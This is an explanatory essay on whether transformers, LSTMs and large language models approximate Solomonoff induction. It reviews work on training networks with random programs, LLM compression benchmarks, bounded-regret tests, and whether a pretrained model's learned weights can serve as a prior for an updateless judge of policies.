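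Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the result on tasks simple enough for them to calculate the best possible behaviour. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. After training, their LSTMs, networks that read one symbol at a time and keep a running memory, behaved almost exactly like the ideal Bayesian agents. The researchers could also reconstruct the Bayesian agent's running totals from an LSTM's memory with little error. Reconstructing the LSTM's memory from those totals worked less well, probably because the LSTMs kept details that the Bayesian agent discards, such as the order of observations.

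In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on the two-coin example. They trained a second transformer on coins whose bias was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then tested both on the same sequences from the 80% and 20% coins. Over 256 predictions, the transformer trained on the two coins had a total log-loss 2.293 bits lower than the other. For exact Bayesian predictors with the same two priors, the difference is 2.290 bits.

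Hidden structure was harder to learn. In one family of sources, each symbol stood for a pair of states from two independent processes, and the code linking symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers had a regret of about 0.14 bits per symbol, slightly worse than the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040 bits, close to the 0.038 bits of a Bayesian predictor that uses them.

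The transformers also shared the Bayesian predictor's weaknesses. Feder and Urbanke took a family of sources whose code had stayed fixed during training and scrambled the code for the test. After 1,024 symbols of one such source, a Bayesian predictor with the training prior still had a regret of 2.299 bits per symbol, and the transformer had 2.309. A network trained on a narrow range of sources acquires a narrow prior, so a network meant to learn anything computable needs to be trained on a very broad range.

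### Random programs as training data

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on data from the broadest range of sources available, the programs of a universal machine. If the trainer writes each program by tossing coins, the Bayesian mixture of these sources is Solomonoff's prior.

Nobody can do this exactly, because there are infinitely many programs, some run forever without printing anything, and an output can be endless. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore define a reduced prior that includes only programs of at most L bits, each run for at most s steps, and only the first n symbols of each output. They prove that as more outputs are sampled, their frequencies converge to this reduced prior, and that the reduced prior converges to Solomonoff's as L, s and n increase without limit. They prove the same for a normalised version, in which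 the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to one, as a network's do.

The programs can be drawn from distributions other than fair coin tosses. Let Q be any computable distribution over infinite program texts that gives every finite opening a positive probability, with that probability shrinking to zero as the opening of any one text gets longer. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that running programs drawn from Q on one universal machine produces exactly the universal prior of another universal machine. A trainer can therefore favour interesting programs without losing universality.

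Changing Q still amounts to changing the reference machine. This has little effect on a predictor with enough data, but it can reverse an updateless overseer's verdict.

For their experiments, Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote a minimal programming language called BrainPhoque. Its seven instructions move a pointer along the memory, raise or lower the number it points to, open or close a loop, and print. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and could print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17.

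The experiments compared five kinds of network: plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, recurrent networks with an added stack, recurrent networks with an added memory tape, and transformers. Each kind came in three sizes, and each size was trained from three random starting points. Each network trained for 500,000 updates on batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in total, each up to 256 symbols long. The largest transformer had only six layers. Separate networks were trained on three families of data, and each was tested on 6,000 new sequences from its own family.

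In the Markov sources, the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits, whose values also determine how many of them matter. The Context Tree Weighting algorithm computes the exact Bayesian mixture over all such sources up to a chosen depth. The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM matched it or came very close. This is the paper's best evidence that a network can reproduce a large Bayesian mixture, although this mixture is far narrower than Solomonoff's and an ordinary computer can calculate it directly.

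The **algorithmic tasks** were 15 problems such as reversing a string, adding binary numbers and computing square roots. Each network trained on all of them together and was scored only on its predictions of the answers. Larger networks did better, and the largest transformer did best by a clear margin.

**Random programs.** There was no ideal predictor to compare with, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on Solomonoff induction's log-loss. They took the program behind each test sequence, deleted instructions that made no difference, and counted log₂ 7 bits (about 2.8) for each remaining instruction. Every network had a lower loss than this limit, which is impressive because the calculation uses the actual program and the networks had only its output.

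But the limit is loose. A program of 20 instructions gives a limit of 56 bits. If a program of 10 instructions prints the same sequence, Solomonoff induction loses at most 28 bits, and the deletions might not produce that shorter program. A network could therefore lose fewer bits than the limit and still predict much worse than Solomonoff induction.

Also, only about one program in 5,000 printed anything other than a regular pattern, which suggests that only about 13,000 of the 64 million training sequences were irregular. Grau-Moya and colleagues found a different Q that raised the share of programs with irregular output from 0.02% to 2.5%, but they published before retraining the networks on it.

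They also tested whether networks trained on random programs could predict the other two families, algorithmic tasks and Markov sources. Transformers showed a small gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs transferred best to the Markov sources. The baseline in both cases was a predictor that gives every symbol the same probability, which is easy to beat. The paper's abstract describes the networks as "capable of learning universal prediction strategies", which seems generous given the size of these gains.

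The transformers were trained on sequences of 256 symbols. When they were tested on sequences of 1,024, their predictions deteriorated quickly after symbol 256 and were often ten times worse than those of the other networks. LSTMs performed best. Ortega and colleagues had warned that the theory gives no guarantee beyond the training length. This is a serious gap in a substitute for Solomonoff induction, whose error bound holds for data of any length.

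### What the convergence proof assumes

The proof that a network's predictions converge to Solomonoff's assumes that the network is large enough to represent the prior, that training finds the right weights, and that the supply of samples is unlimited. To reach the full prior and not just the reduced one, the limits on program length, running time and sequence length must also grow forever. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the assumptions about capacity and learning unrealistic, and acknowledge that the conclusion follows from them "tautologically". They don't claim that their networks have Solomonoff induction's universality. The experiments also don't show how close any network came to even the reduced prior, because nobody calculated that prior's predictions.

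A network may lack the capacity to reproduce programs that run for many steps. The most direct way to reproduce a 1,000-step program would take about 1,000 layers, though transformers can take shortcuts through some computations. A network can also write out intermediate steps. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to execute random programs by writing out one small step at a time. It then correctly ran human-written programs, including ones for binary multiplication and logic puzzles. This makes the capacity assumption more plausible, but the transformer received each program as input, whereas Solomonoff induction has to infer it from the output.

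A neural network with enough capacity may still not use it well. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, divides a transformer's excess log-loss into two parts. One part comes from information that matters for the next symbol but is missing from the transformer's internal summary of the input, and the other comes from the final stage misusing information that the summary contains. Bayesian guarantees proved for special cases don't automatically extend to transformers in general.

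In practice, training gets close to the lowest possible loss but doesn't reach it. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied how much of the Bayesian guarantee still holds in that case. Let η be the network's extra log-loss relative to the exact mixture, summed over a whole sequence and averaged over the training distribution. If sources are drawn from the prior, the network's extra prediction error is at most a constant multiple of η. For a particular source with prior weight w, however, the extra error can be about η/w, which is very large when w is tiny.

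Their proof uses rare opening strings. Suppose a deterministic source has a prior weight of about one in a million and always begins with a string that almost no other source produces. The mixture then gives that opening a probability of about one in a million. A network could match the mixture everywhere except after this opening, where it treats the next 10,000 bits as fair coin tosses. On average, this mistake adds at most 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01 bits to the network's loss. On the rare source, the network loses 10,000 bits over that stretch, while the exact mixture loses at most about 20 bits on the whole sequence.

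A test on 6,000 random sequences would almost certainly miss the flaw, because the opening would appear in only about one such test in 170. Good average scores are therefore weak evidence of how a network predicts in unusual worlds, and an overseer may want to judge what an agent would do in one. Li and Teng show that training on more examples of the neglected sources fixes the problem, but the trainer has to know which sources those are.

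### Pretraining on random computation since 2024

The 2024 networks predicted only artificial sequences. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) tested whether training on random computation also helps with real data. Bloem passed random characters through LSTMs with random weights, then passed some of the outputs through more random LSTMs. In theory, enough rounds cover everything a universal machine can produce in a given time, but the guarantee weakens exponentially with each round.

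Bloem trained transformers on about 20 million of these sequences and tested them on Wikipedia, a German book and computer code, without training them on any real data. They predicted all of these better than a simple Markov model fitted to the same input, and larger transformers did better still. But on most of the artificial test sources, they did no better than the Markov model. They also failed to master a source that prints six random bits and then the same bits in reverse. Bloem points out that a truly universal predictor would learn this source easily, and admits that "universal" is a slight overstatement.

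When Bloem further trained one of these transformers on Wikipedia or the code of the Linux operating system, it reached roughly the same final performance as a new network, but about a million examples sooner. That figure doesn't include the 20 million artificial examples used to pretrain it, so the pretrained network would have to be reused many times to reduce the total amount of training.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2024 recipe more directly. One set of networks trained on programs drawn from a fixed prior that favours short programs, much like Solomonoff's. Another set trained on programs from a generator, a second network that earned rewards for programs that extended what the network in training had recently been learning. Both sets used the same programming language, so only the probabilities of the programs differed.

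Networks trained with the generator got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and music as computing power increased, while those trained on the fixed prior improved much more slowly. Neither kind was trained on any such data, though the researchers used some text and DNA to choose training settings. The networks trained with the generator could also work out a new task, such as reversing a string, from examples in their input with almost 100% accuracy. Those trained on the fixed prior showed little of this ability.

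The reason seems to be that useful programs are extremely rare under the fixed prior. In a sample of 164 million programs, Cowsik and colleagues found none that printed the Fibonacci numbers or a geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence. The generator had found programs for all four by round 512 of training, while random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

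This work supports the general idea behind the 2024 paper but weakens the case for its method. Training on random computation teaches networks patterns that carry over to real data, and the benefit has grown with scale so far. However, sampling from a fixed universal prior is a slow way to get that benefit. The theorem about Q allows a trainer to change the programs' probabilities as long as none becomes zero, but the prior produced by Cowsik and colleagues' method favours programs that helped one particular network learn. That is a sensible way to choose training data, but it gives an overseer no reason to think the worlds those programs describe are more likely.

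Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) moved further from the universal prior in *Procedural Pretraining*. They first trained language models briefly on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates, using as little as 0.1% to 0.3% of the training data for this stage. Models of up to 1.3 billion parameters then reached the same loss with 55% of the usual data for ordinary text, 67% for code and 86% for informal mathematics. In tests on smaller models, the benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the sequences, so it came from their structure. But people had picked these algorithms by hand, and learning from less human text is no evidence that the finished model approximates Solomonoff induction.

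The same applies to *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), which used grids of cells that repeatedly update one another. Training on these grids before language training worked better than an equivalent first stage of web text. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes a search for data-generating programs that ranks each program by how well a network performs after training on its output. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) replaces the 2024 prior over arbitrary programs with one designed to share the statistics of natural text. In each case the researchers chose the training data for its usefulness on human data, which meant giving up neutrality between computable worlds.

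More computation can't give a network everything it needs to judge policies. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish patterns shared by many kinds of data from facts about a particular world, and point out that those facts must come from contact with that world. A network trained only on random programs has no information about frost, heaters or the price of a ruined crop. It would have to get all of this from its input to judge the greenhouse policy, and the networks trained purely on random computation took inputs of 256 to 4,096 symbols.

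## Do large language models predict and compress as a universal prior would?

Large language models contain information about frost, heaters and crops because developers train them on human writing. Developers don't train them to imitate a universal prior, but several researchers have argued that ordinary training on text makes a network approximate Solomonoff induction. If they are right, an overseer could get both a broad prior and knowledge of the world from the same model.

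Whether they are right depends on what "approximates" means. It could mean any of four things:

- The model compresses many kinds of data well.
- The model has bounded regret, so its total log-loss never exceeds a rival predictor's by more than a fixed number of bits.
- The model prefers simple programs, and so expects data that a short program could have produced.
- The model gives rival hypotheses about the same prior weights as Solomonoff's prior does.

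A model could compress well without having bounded regret, and it could prefer simple programs but weight them quite differently than Solomonoff's prior does. Much of the published evidence is about compression.

### How a predictor becomes a compressor

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor of the next symbol into a file compressor. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part for the actual first symbol, divides that part among the possible second symbols, and so on. At the end, it writes enough binary digits to identify a range wholly inside the last interval.

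Take the Bayesian predictor for the 80% and 20% coins, and suppose three tosses all land heads.

| Toss | Predicted probability of heads | Interval the coder keeps |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0 to 0.50 |
| Second | 68% | 0 to 0.34 |
| Third | 76% | 0 to 0.26 |

Binary fractions that begin with the digits 00 fill the range from 0 to 0.25, which fits inside the last interval, so the coder can store the three tosses in two bits by writing 00. If the tosses instead land heads, tails, heads, the last interval runs from 0.34 to 0.42, and the shortest code that fits is 01011. A less expected sequence ends in a narrower interval and needs more digits.

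The width of the last interval is the probability the predictor gave the whole sequence, so the code's length is the predictor's total log-loss in bits, plus at most about two bits for rounding. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that compression therefore depends almost entirely on how good the model's predictions are. Developers train language models to minimise log-loss, so they are in effect training them to compress.

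To decompress the file, the receiver runs the same predictor, divides the interval in the same way and checks which part contains the fraction. This works only if the receiver has a copy of the predictor.

Solomonoff's prior would be an excellent compressor if it could be computed, because its regret bound also limits how much longer its compressed files could be than those of any computable compressor.

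### Compression rates, with and without the model

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, with arithmetic coding to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches, recorded speech and random data. They cut the data into 2,048-byte pieces, and the model started afresh on each one. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original. The four conventional compressors at the top worked on the uncut data.

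| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
| LZMA2 (general purpose) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |
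| Chinchilla, counting its own size | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 | 14,100.8 |

(The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla even better figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.)

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although it was trained mainly on text. It did this by *in-context learning*, picking up patterns from the input without any change to its weights. A small transformer, with 3.2 million parameters, made image and speech files more than twice as large. It was also trained on a narrower range of data than Chinchilla, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and training data. Chinchilla's result for text is less surprising, because its training data included Wikipedia.

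Chinchilla does worse than standard compressors such as LZMA2 once the model counts as part of the compressed file. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, while the dataset is only one gigabyte. On text, Chinchilla saves about 15% of the original size compared with LZMA2, so it would have to compress roughly 950 gigabytes of similar text to offset its own size. Delétang and colleagues found that each dataset size has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters add more bytes than they save.

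The number of parameters doesn't matter to someone who only wants good predictions, but it does matter in a comparison with Solomonoff's prior, which weights each hypothesis by the length of its program. Written out in full, Chinchilla is a program of about 1.1 trillion bits. Solomonoff induction is guaranteed to match Chinchilla's loss only to within that many extra bits, so the guarantee is worthless on a file of 8 billion bits. Solomonoff induction would start the file with no earlier data, while Chinchilla has already been trained on much of the internet.

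A fairer comparison would use *prequential coding*. The sender and receiver both start with an untrained network and train it on the file as they encode and decode it, so the only overhead is the training script. Delétang and colleagues mention this method but found that it needed too much computation for their models. The usual figures therefore show how much a network has learned but reveal little about the prior it started from.

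Nobody can compress the random data, and Chinchilla made it 0.8% longer, adding about 130 bits per piece. A mixture that gave pure randomness a prior weight of 1/8 would lose at most 3 bits per piece. Some of Chinchilla's loss may come from feeding raw bytes to a text model. Still, a very good compressor can have a large regret relative to a very simple one.

Low log-loss on the next symbol doesn't guarantee good predictions further ahead. When Delétang and colleagues had Chinchilla complete the right-hand half of images, row by row, its output looked plausible at first but got worse as errors accumulated. An overseer who wants to know where a policy leads would be asking the model for long continuations like these.

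### Newer results

Text compression has continued to improve. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) combines a language model of only 135 million parameters with several simple predictors that learn during compression. It reduced 100 megabytes of Wikipedia to 11.7 megabytes, less than a third the size of gzip's output. That figure can't include the model, which would take up 17 megabytes even at one bit per parameter. *Information Capacity* (2025) confirms that larger models compress text better but require more computation.

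Audio is a harder test of generality. Earlier work had used 8-bit recordings, whose quality is too low for most real uses. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026) also tested the 16-bit and 24-bit formats that people listen to and work with. It compared FLAC with Llama 2, a text model with 7 billion parameters, and with transformers trained on audio for the study. These are the results on two of its datasets, again as a percentage of the original size.

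| Recording | FLAC | Llama 2, trained on text | Transformer trained on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speech | 57 | 61 | 47 |
| 24-bit commercial music | 61 | 93 | 68 |

Llama 2 did worse than FLAC on 11 of the 12 datasets. The transformers trained on audio beat FLAC at 8 and 16 bits but not at 24, perhaps because the lowest bits of 24-bit recordings are mostly noise, which FLAC handles about as well as possible. So the finding that text models compress sound well depended partly on the recordings. Llama 2 is old and fairly small, and a current model might do better.

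Language models compress text very well, and some of that ability carries over to other data. This supports the first meaning of "approximates", though a simple program written for a particular kind of data can compress it better than a text model can.

### The theoretical case

Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, propose that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing prediction method. One reason they give is that transformers can in principle emulate any Turing machine. They also draw on the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which holds that a network with random weights already contains small subnetworks that could do nearly as well as the whole network if trained alone. A recurrent network needs only 1,058 neurons to emulate a universal Turing machine, so Young and Witbrock suggest that a large random network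 contains something close to every program, and that training gives more weight to the useful ones, much as a Bayesian update would.

Young and Witbrock also collect evidence against their proposal. Transformers trained on formal tasks generalised well on those that a machine with a small fixed memory could solve, and worse on those that needed more memory. Numbers inside a network have limited precision, which restricts how much it can store. The transformers that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on random programs also failed on sequences longer than those in training. Young and Witbrock think an outdated way of encoding positions may explain that failure.

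Young and Witbrock therefore offer weaker versions of the hypothesis. A transformer might resemble a Solomonoff inductor with limited memory, or a Bayesian mixture of machines simpler than Turing machines. An overseer using such a model would have to expect it to neglect worlds whose regularities take a lot of memory to work out. Even if a network can run every program, it may give most of them hardly any weight, and Young and Witbrock don't measure how much weight each program gets.

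Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to have a proof. For any string x, they construct programs that print x and then continue it. Each program contains the arithmetic code for x, the number of decoding steps, and a random seed s for generating the continuation. The network isn't part of the program, because Wan and Mei build it into the universal machine. They then define

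M̄(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(x, s),

where the sum runs over all seeds and ℓ(x, s) is the length of the program. These programs are among those that Solomonoff's prior M counts, so M̄(x) can't exceed M(x). Further training lowers the network's log-loss on x, which shortens the arithmetic code and brings M̄(x) closer to M(x).

This gives a lower bound on M, but Wan and Mei want a result about predictions. They replace Solomonoff's ratio for the next symbol, M(xb)/M(x), with M̄(xb)/M̄(x), on the assumption that the learned distribution M̄ is already close to M. The lower bound alone does not justify this replacement, as these invented numbers show.

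| | x | x followed by 0 | x followed by 1 | Probability that 0 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 90% |
| M̄ | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 20% |

Every value of M̄ is below the corresponding value of M, yet the two make opposite predictions.

The rest of the derivation shows that M̄ predicts almost exactly as the network does, which is expected because Wan and Mei built M̄ from the network's own code lengths. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make a similar criticism in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They point out that a lower bound can keep rising without ever getting close to M, because M also counts all the programs unrelated to the network. They add that a later version of Wan and Mei's paper explicitly assumes that M̄ is close to M.

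Wan and Mei also report an experiment in which language models classified texts better when their input contained examples that had been difficult for them rather than easy. The gain was largest for smaller models. This finding is useful, but hard examples would also be more informative on many other theories of learning.

Building the network into the universal machine causes a further problem. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that any computable predictor approximates Solomonoff induction on some machine. This can be arranged by choosing a machine on which the predictor has a very short program, then stopping the search before it reaches any others. Even a predictor that always forecasts rain would qualify. Unless someone fixes the machine in advance, the claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction doesn't distinguish them from any other computable predictor.

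### Testing for bounded regret

Bounded regret is easier to test, because the test requires only another predictor and some sequences. No computable predictor can have bounded regret relative to every other computable predictor, but a language model might have it relative to particular ones.

Zenil and colleagues tested this in a paper first posted in January 2026 and since revised. They used 26 checkpoints (saved versions of language models) from five model families, with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters. Instead of all possible programs, the test used 177,591 short ones that print endless sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some print one digit forever or repeat a pattern of up to five digits, but most compute each digit from the previous two. Programs with shorter descriptions got more prior weight. Description lengths ranged from 3.58 to 20.43 bits, so the simplest programs got about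 117,000 times the weight of the most complex.

The competing predictor was the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) code, which uses neither programs nor the order of the digits. It counts how often each digit has appeared, adds one half to each count, and assigns probabilities in proportion to the results. After 0, 0, 1, it gives another 0 a probability of 2.5/4.5, or 56%.

A mixture that gives the KT code a prior weight of 0.10 needs at most −log₂(0.10) = 3.32 more bits than the KT code to encode any sequence. Zenil and colleagues built such a mixture and found that the largest gap was 3.316 bits. They then looked for the sequence on which each language model did worst relative to the KT code. After 24 digits, the best model needed 4.5 more bits than the KT code, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128.

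These are large gaps. A predictor that ignored the data and always gave each digit a probability of one third would trail the KT code by at most about 32 bits over 24 digits. The median model did worse than that on its worst sequence. To fall 128 bits behind, a model must have given the digit that came next a probability of less than 3% on average, so it was confidently wrong many times.

The limit of 3.32 bits is somewhat arbitrary. If Zenil and colleagues had compared the models with a mixture that gave the KT code a weight of 1%, the limit would have been 6.64 bits. Bounded regret depends on whether the gap ever stops growing, and 24 digits are too few to tell. Zenil and colleagues therefore extended the test to 256 digits for some of the models.

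The gap leveled off for the three models closest to the limit. Between digits 96 and 256, it stayed at 6.7 to 8.3 bits for a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters, 7.2 to 7.7 bits for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion, and 12.0 to 13.1 bits for a Ministral model with 14 billion. A mixture that gave the KT code a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192 would behave the same way. For three other models, the gap kept growing, though more slowly than the sequence. At the fastest growth rate observed, quadrupling the sequence length would multiply the gap by about 2.3, so the extra loss per digit was still falling.

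Some language models may therefore have bounded regret compared with this one simple rival, and others apparently don't.

### How far to trust these tests

Zenil and colleagues tested models that were small by current standards and compressed to 1.9 to 8.5 bits per parameter. Larger models might do better. Compression probably matters less than size, because the same model got nearly the same result at different levels of compression. A model with 35 billion parameters trailed by 35 to 39 bits at every level, and one with 31 billion trailed by 121 to 128 bits.

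The unusual input is a bigger concern. Each model was given a bare string of digits at the start of a document, unlike most of its training text, so it might reasonably have assigned some probability to the string ending or a different character appearing. Zenil and colleagues discarded the probability that a model assigned to anything except the three digits, which was as much as 83% for one model, and rescaled the rest. The three models whose gaps levelled off also had the most probability discarded, so even the favourable result may come partly from the method.

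The paper also recommends the Coding Theorem Method, which Zenil helped develop, as a better route to universal induction. The method estimates the probabilities in Solomonoff's prior by running huge numbers of small programs. Zenil's stake in this alternative is a reason to read the title's sweeping claim with caution. The measurements are more trustworthy, since the paper includes the code behind them and limits its conclusions to these models reading digits in this format.

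They also tested whether each model's predictions could come from any mixture of the 177,591 programs, whatever the weights. In 80 of 91 cases they could not, and in the other 11 the models' outputs varied too much between identical requests to tell. This result is less damaging than it sounds, because Solomonoff's own prior would also fail the test, since it gives weight to programs outside the list.

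Cole Wyeth got a more favourable result in *LLM In-Context Learning as Approximating Solomonoff*. Wyeth, who had co-written one of the papers that make the claim, ran a simple test of it. He generated 10,000 binary sequences by running random programs, using software adapted from Grau-Moya and colleagues, and had several sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, predict them. Every size easily beat predictors that look only at the last few bits. A transformer that Wyeth had trained on random programs was only slightly better than the GPT-2 models, though he had trained it for about a tenth as long as Grau-Moya and colleagues trained theirs.

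Larger GPT-2 models weren't consistently better, except perhaps on long sequences. Wyeth, who did the work in a week, concluded it was still unclear whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that happens to work reasonably well on this task.

The two sets of results are compatible. Wyeth measured average loss on typical outputs of random programs, and most of those outputs are very regular. Zenil and colleagues looked for the sequence on which each model did worst. A model can do well on average and still predict some sequences very badly, and an overseer who wants a verdict about an unusual world needs to worry about those failures.

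### Do language models prefer simple programs?

There is some evidence that neural networks favour simplicity even before training. Sterkenburg discusses an experiment by Mingard and colleagues, who repeatedly gave a network random weights and recorded which Boolean function it computed (a rule that turns a string of bits into a yes or no). A function's probability fell roughly exponentially with the length of its compressed description, as in Solomonoff's prior.

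Sterkenburg finds this interesting, and possibly important for explaining why networks generalise well, but he objects to treating it as a sign of Solomonoff's prior. Mingard and colleagues measured simplicity with one particular compression algorithm, and every predictor favours data that are simple by some measure, even if that measure is only the predictor's own code lengths. An overseer would have to ask which kind of simplicity a network favours and whether that kind suits the world she is judging.

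For trained language models, the evidence depends on how researchers format the data. Zenil and colleagues measured whether a model lost more bits on sequences from longer programs, using a scale on which 0 matches their mixture of programs and 1 matches the KT code, which has no preference for short programs. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score fell from 1.42 for the smallest model to 0.08 for the largest, but in the Gemma family it rose from 0.70 to 1.63. When the researchers put a space after each digit, most of the Qwen trend disappeared, and one Gemma model moved from 2.47 to −1.74. They concluded that they had found no effect of size in either direction. Later training to turn a model into an assistant also made little difference in the two model families where they tested it.

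A stronger preference for short programs may not improve predictions. In a separate experiment, Zenil and colleagues showed several predictors the first 16 bits of 48 sequences and had them predict the next 64. A mixture that weighted programs by length got 65% of the bits right, while one that gave equal weight to every program that fitted the first 16 bits got 75%. This suggests that averaging over many programs can matter more than favoring simple ones, though the result may not hold for larger sets, since the programs came from a list of only 11,250.

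### Which meaning matters for policy approval?

An updateless overseer uses the prior weights directly when she scores a policy, so she depends on the fourth meaning of "approximates", which concerns those weights and has the least evidence. Zenil and colleagues estimated the prior weights that best fitted each model's predictions and compared them between models. The correlation was only about 0.2, whether or not the two models came from the same family. These estimates are rough because no set of weights fitted any model well, but they suggest that language models don't share a single prior over simple sequences and so can't all be close to Solomonoff's.

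Better compression scores wouldn't settle the matter, because compression tests how well a model predicted what happened, while the verdict on paying in Omega's game also depends on how much weight the model gave to outcomes that didn't occur. Suppose two models differ only in the probability they give heads, which is one half for the first and 1/129 for the second. These probabilities lead to opposite verdicts. Yet if the coin lands tails, encoding that result takes 1 bit with the first model and about 0.01 with the second, a difference nobody would notice in a gigabyte of text.

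Bounded regret would be more useful to the overseer because it sets a minimum for the weights. If a model never trails a hypothesis by more than 7 bits on any sequence, its predictions are those of a mixture that gives the hypothesis a weight of at least 2^−7, or 1/128. This is about the best guarantee that the top models in the 256-digit test could offer for the KT code. Even so, it might not settle her verdict, because 1/128 is below the 1/101 at which paying Omega becomes worthwhile.

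She needs prior weights she would endorse, which need not be exactly Solomonoff's, and enough knowledge of the world to work out what each policy would lead to. The compression results are good evidence that language models have much of that knowledge. Whether she should endorse their prior weights depends on what the models learned from, and can't be determined by comparing them with a universal prior.

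## Has a pretrained model already learned too much to serve as a prior?

A language model's probabilities are a posterior given its training text. They can still serve as a prior for an agent's later observations, because a distribution is a prior only relative to some body of evidence. The difficulty is with facts that the training text has settled but that an updateless judge should still treat as open.

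### Training as a change of reference machine

Solomonoff induction starts from a fixed prior and predicts a single sequence, without a training stage. Someone could join a million documents into one sequence, but their order would then count as data, and the predictor might learn that they were sorted alphabetically.

Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, adds a training stage. The construction starts with a *hyperprior* H, which gives a weight to every universal machine U. Each machine has its own Solomonoff prior, P_U. Training on a dataset X multiplies each machine's weight by the probability its prior gave to every document x in X:

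H(U | X) = H(U) · Π P_U(x).

The trained predictor gives a new document y the probability

P(y | X) = Σ H(U | X) · P_U(y),

summed over machines, once the weights have been rescaled to add up to one. The order of the documents makes no difference. If the machine that really generated them had a starting weight of 1/1,024, the predictor's total regret is at most 10 bits, whether it trains on a hundred documents or a billion.

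Young proves that the trained mixture is still a Solomonoff prior, but for a different universal machine. Training therefore replaces one reference machine with another that suits the data better, and every computable hypothesis keeps a nonzero weight.

That is reassuring for a predictor, but not for an updateless judge, whose verdict can depend on the machine. Suppose the hyperprior gives equal weight to machine A, which assigns heads a probability of 0.1% in Omega's game, and machine B, which assigns it 99.9%. The training documents are news reports that the coin landed tails, and each is four times as probable under A as under B.

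| Documents in training | Weight of machine B | Probability of heads | Value of the policy of paying Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | $4,950 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | $1,926 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 6.0% | $503 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 1.6% | $65 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.5% | −$51 |

Four documents reverse the verdict, even though the predictor is as universal as before.

Young offers this as an upper limit on what trained models could achieve, and like Solomonoff's original, it can't be computed. Real language models may be far from it. But any predictor that learns from data moves its weights towards what the data support, so the problem remains even if they are.

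### Bargains that come too late

Even without Omega, an overseer that knows too much can reject a policy that was worth adopting in advance. Suppose two growers know that frost will hit exactly one of their greenhouses tonight, with equal chances. The grower who is spared could lend her spare heater, which would cost her $20 and save the other $100. Each will lend only if she predicts that the other would have done the same. In the afternoon, a policy of lending is worth $40 to each grower (half of $100 minus half of $20). An overseer that has already read the next day's weather report, and knows that a particular grower was spared, values the same policy at −$20 for her.

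A pretrained model has already learned about the events in its training text, but not about anything that happens later. It would therefore approve of lending before next winter's frosts but not before a famous frost of the past. This knowledge is also harmful only in bargains of this kind. For an ordinary policy, such as when to turn on a heater, the extra knowledge only helps.

### A judge that knows too little

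A model trained on less text could avoid this problem, but it might know too little to understand the question. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter language model trained only on English text from before 1931. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, talkie's output treats a second world war as unlikely and describes people in 2026 travelling by steamship and railroad and reading penny novels. Such a model could hardly predict the effects of a policy for managing a data centre.

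The overseer could explain data centres in the model's input, but the explanation would also give a model whose training data ends in 1930 evidence that people later built them. She needs a training cutoff late enough for the model to understand the problem but early enough to leave the relevant facts open. For some problems there may be no such cutoff, because the documents that explain the problem also reveal those facts.

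### Models that stop at a date

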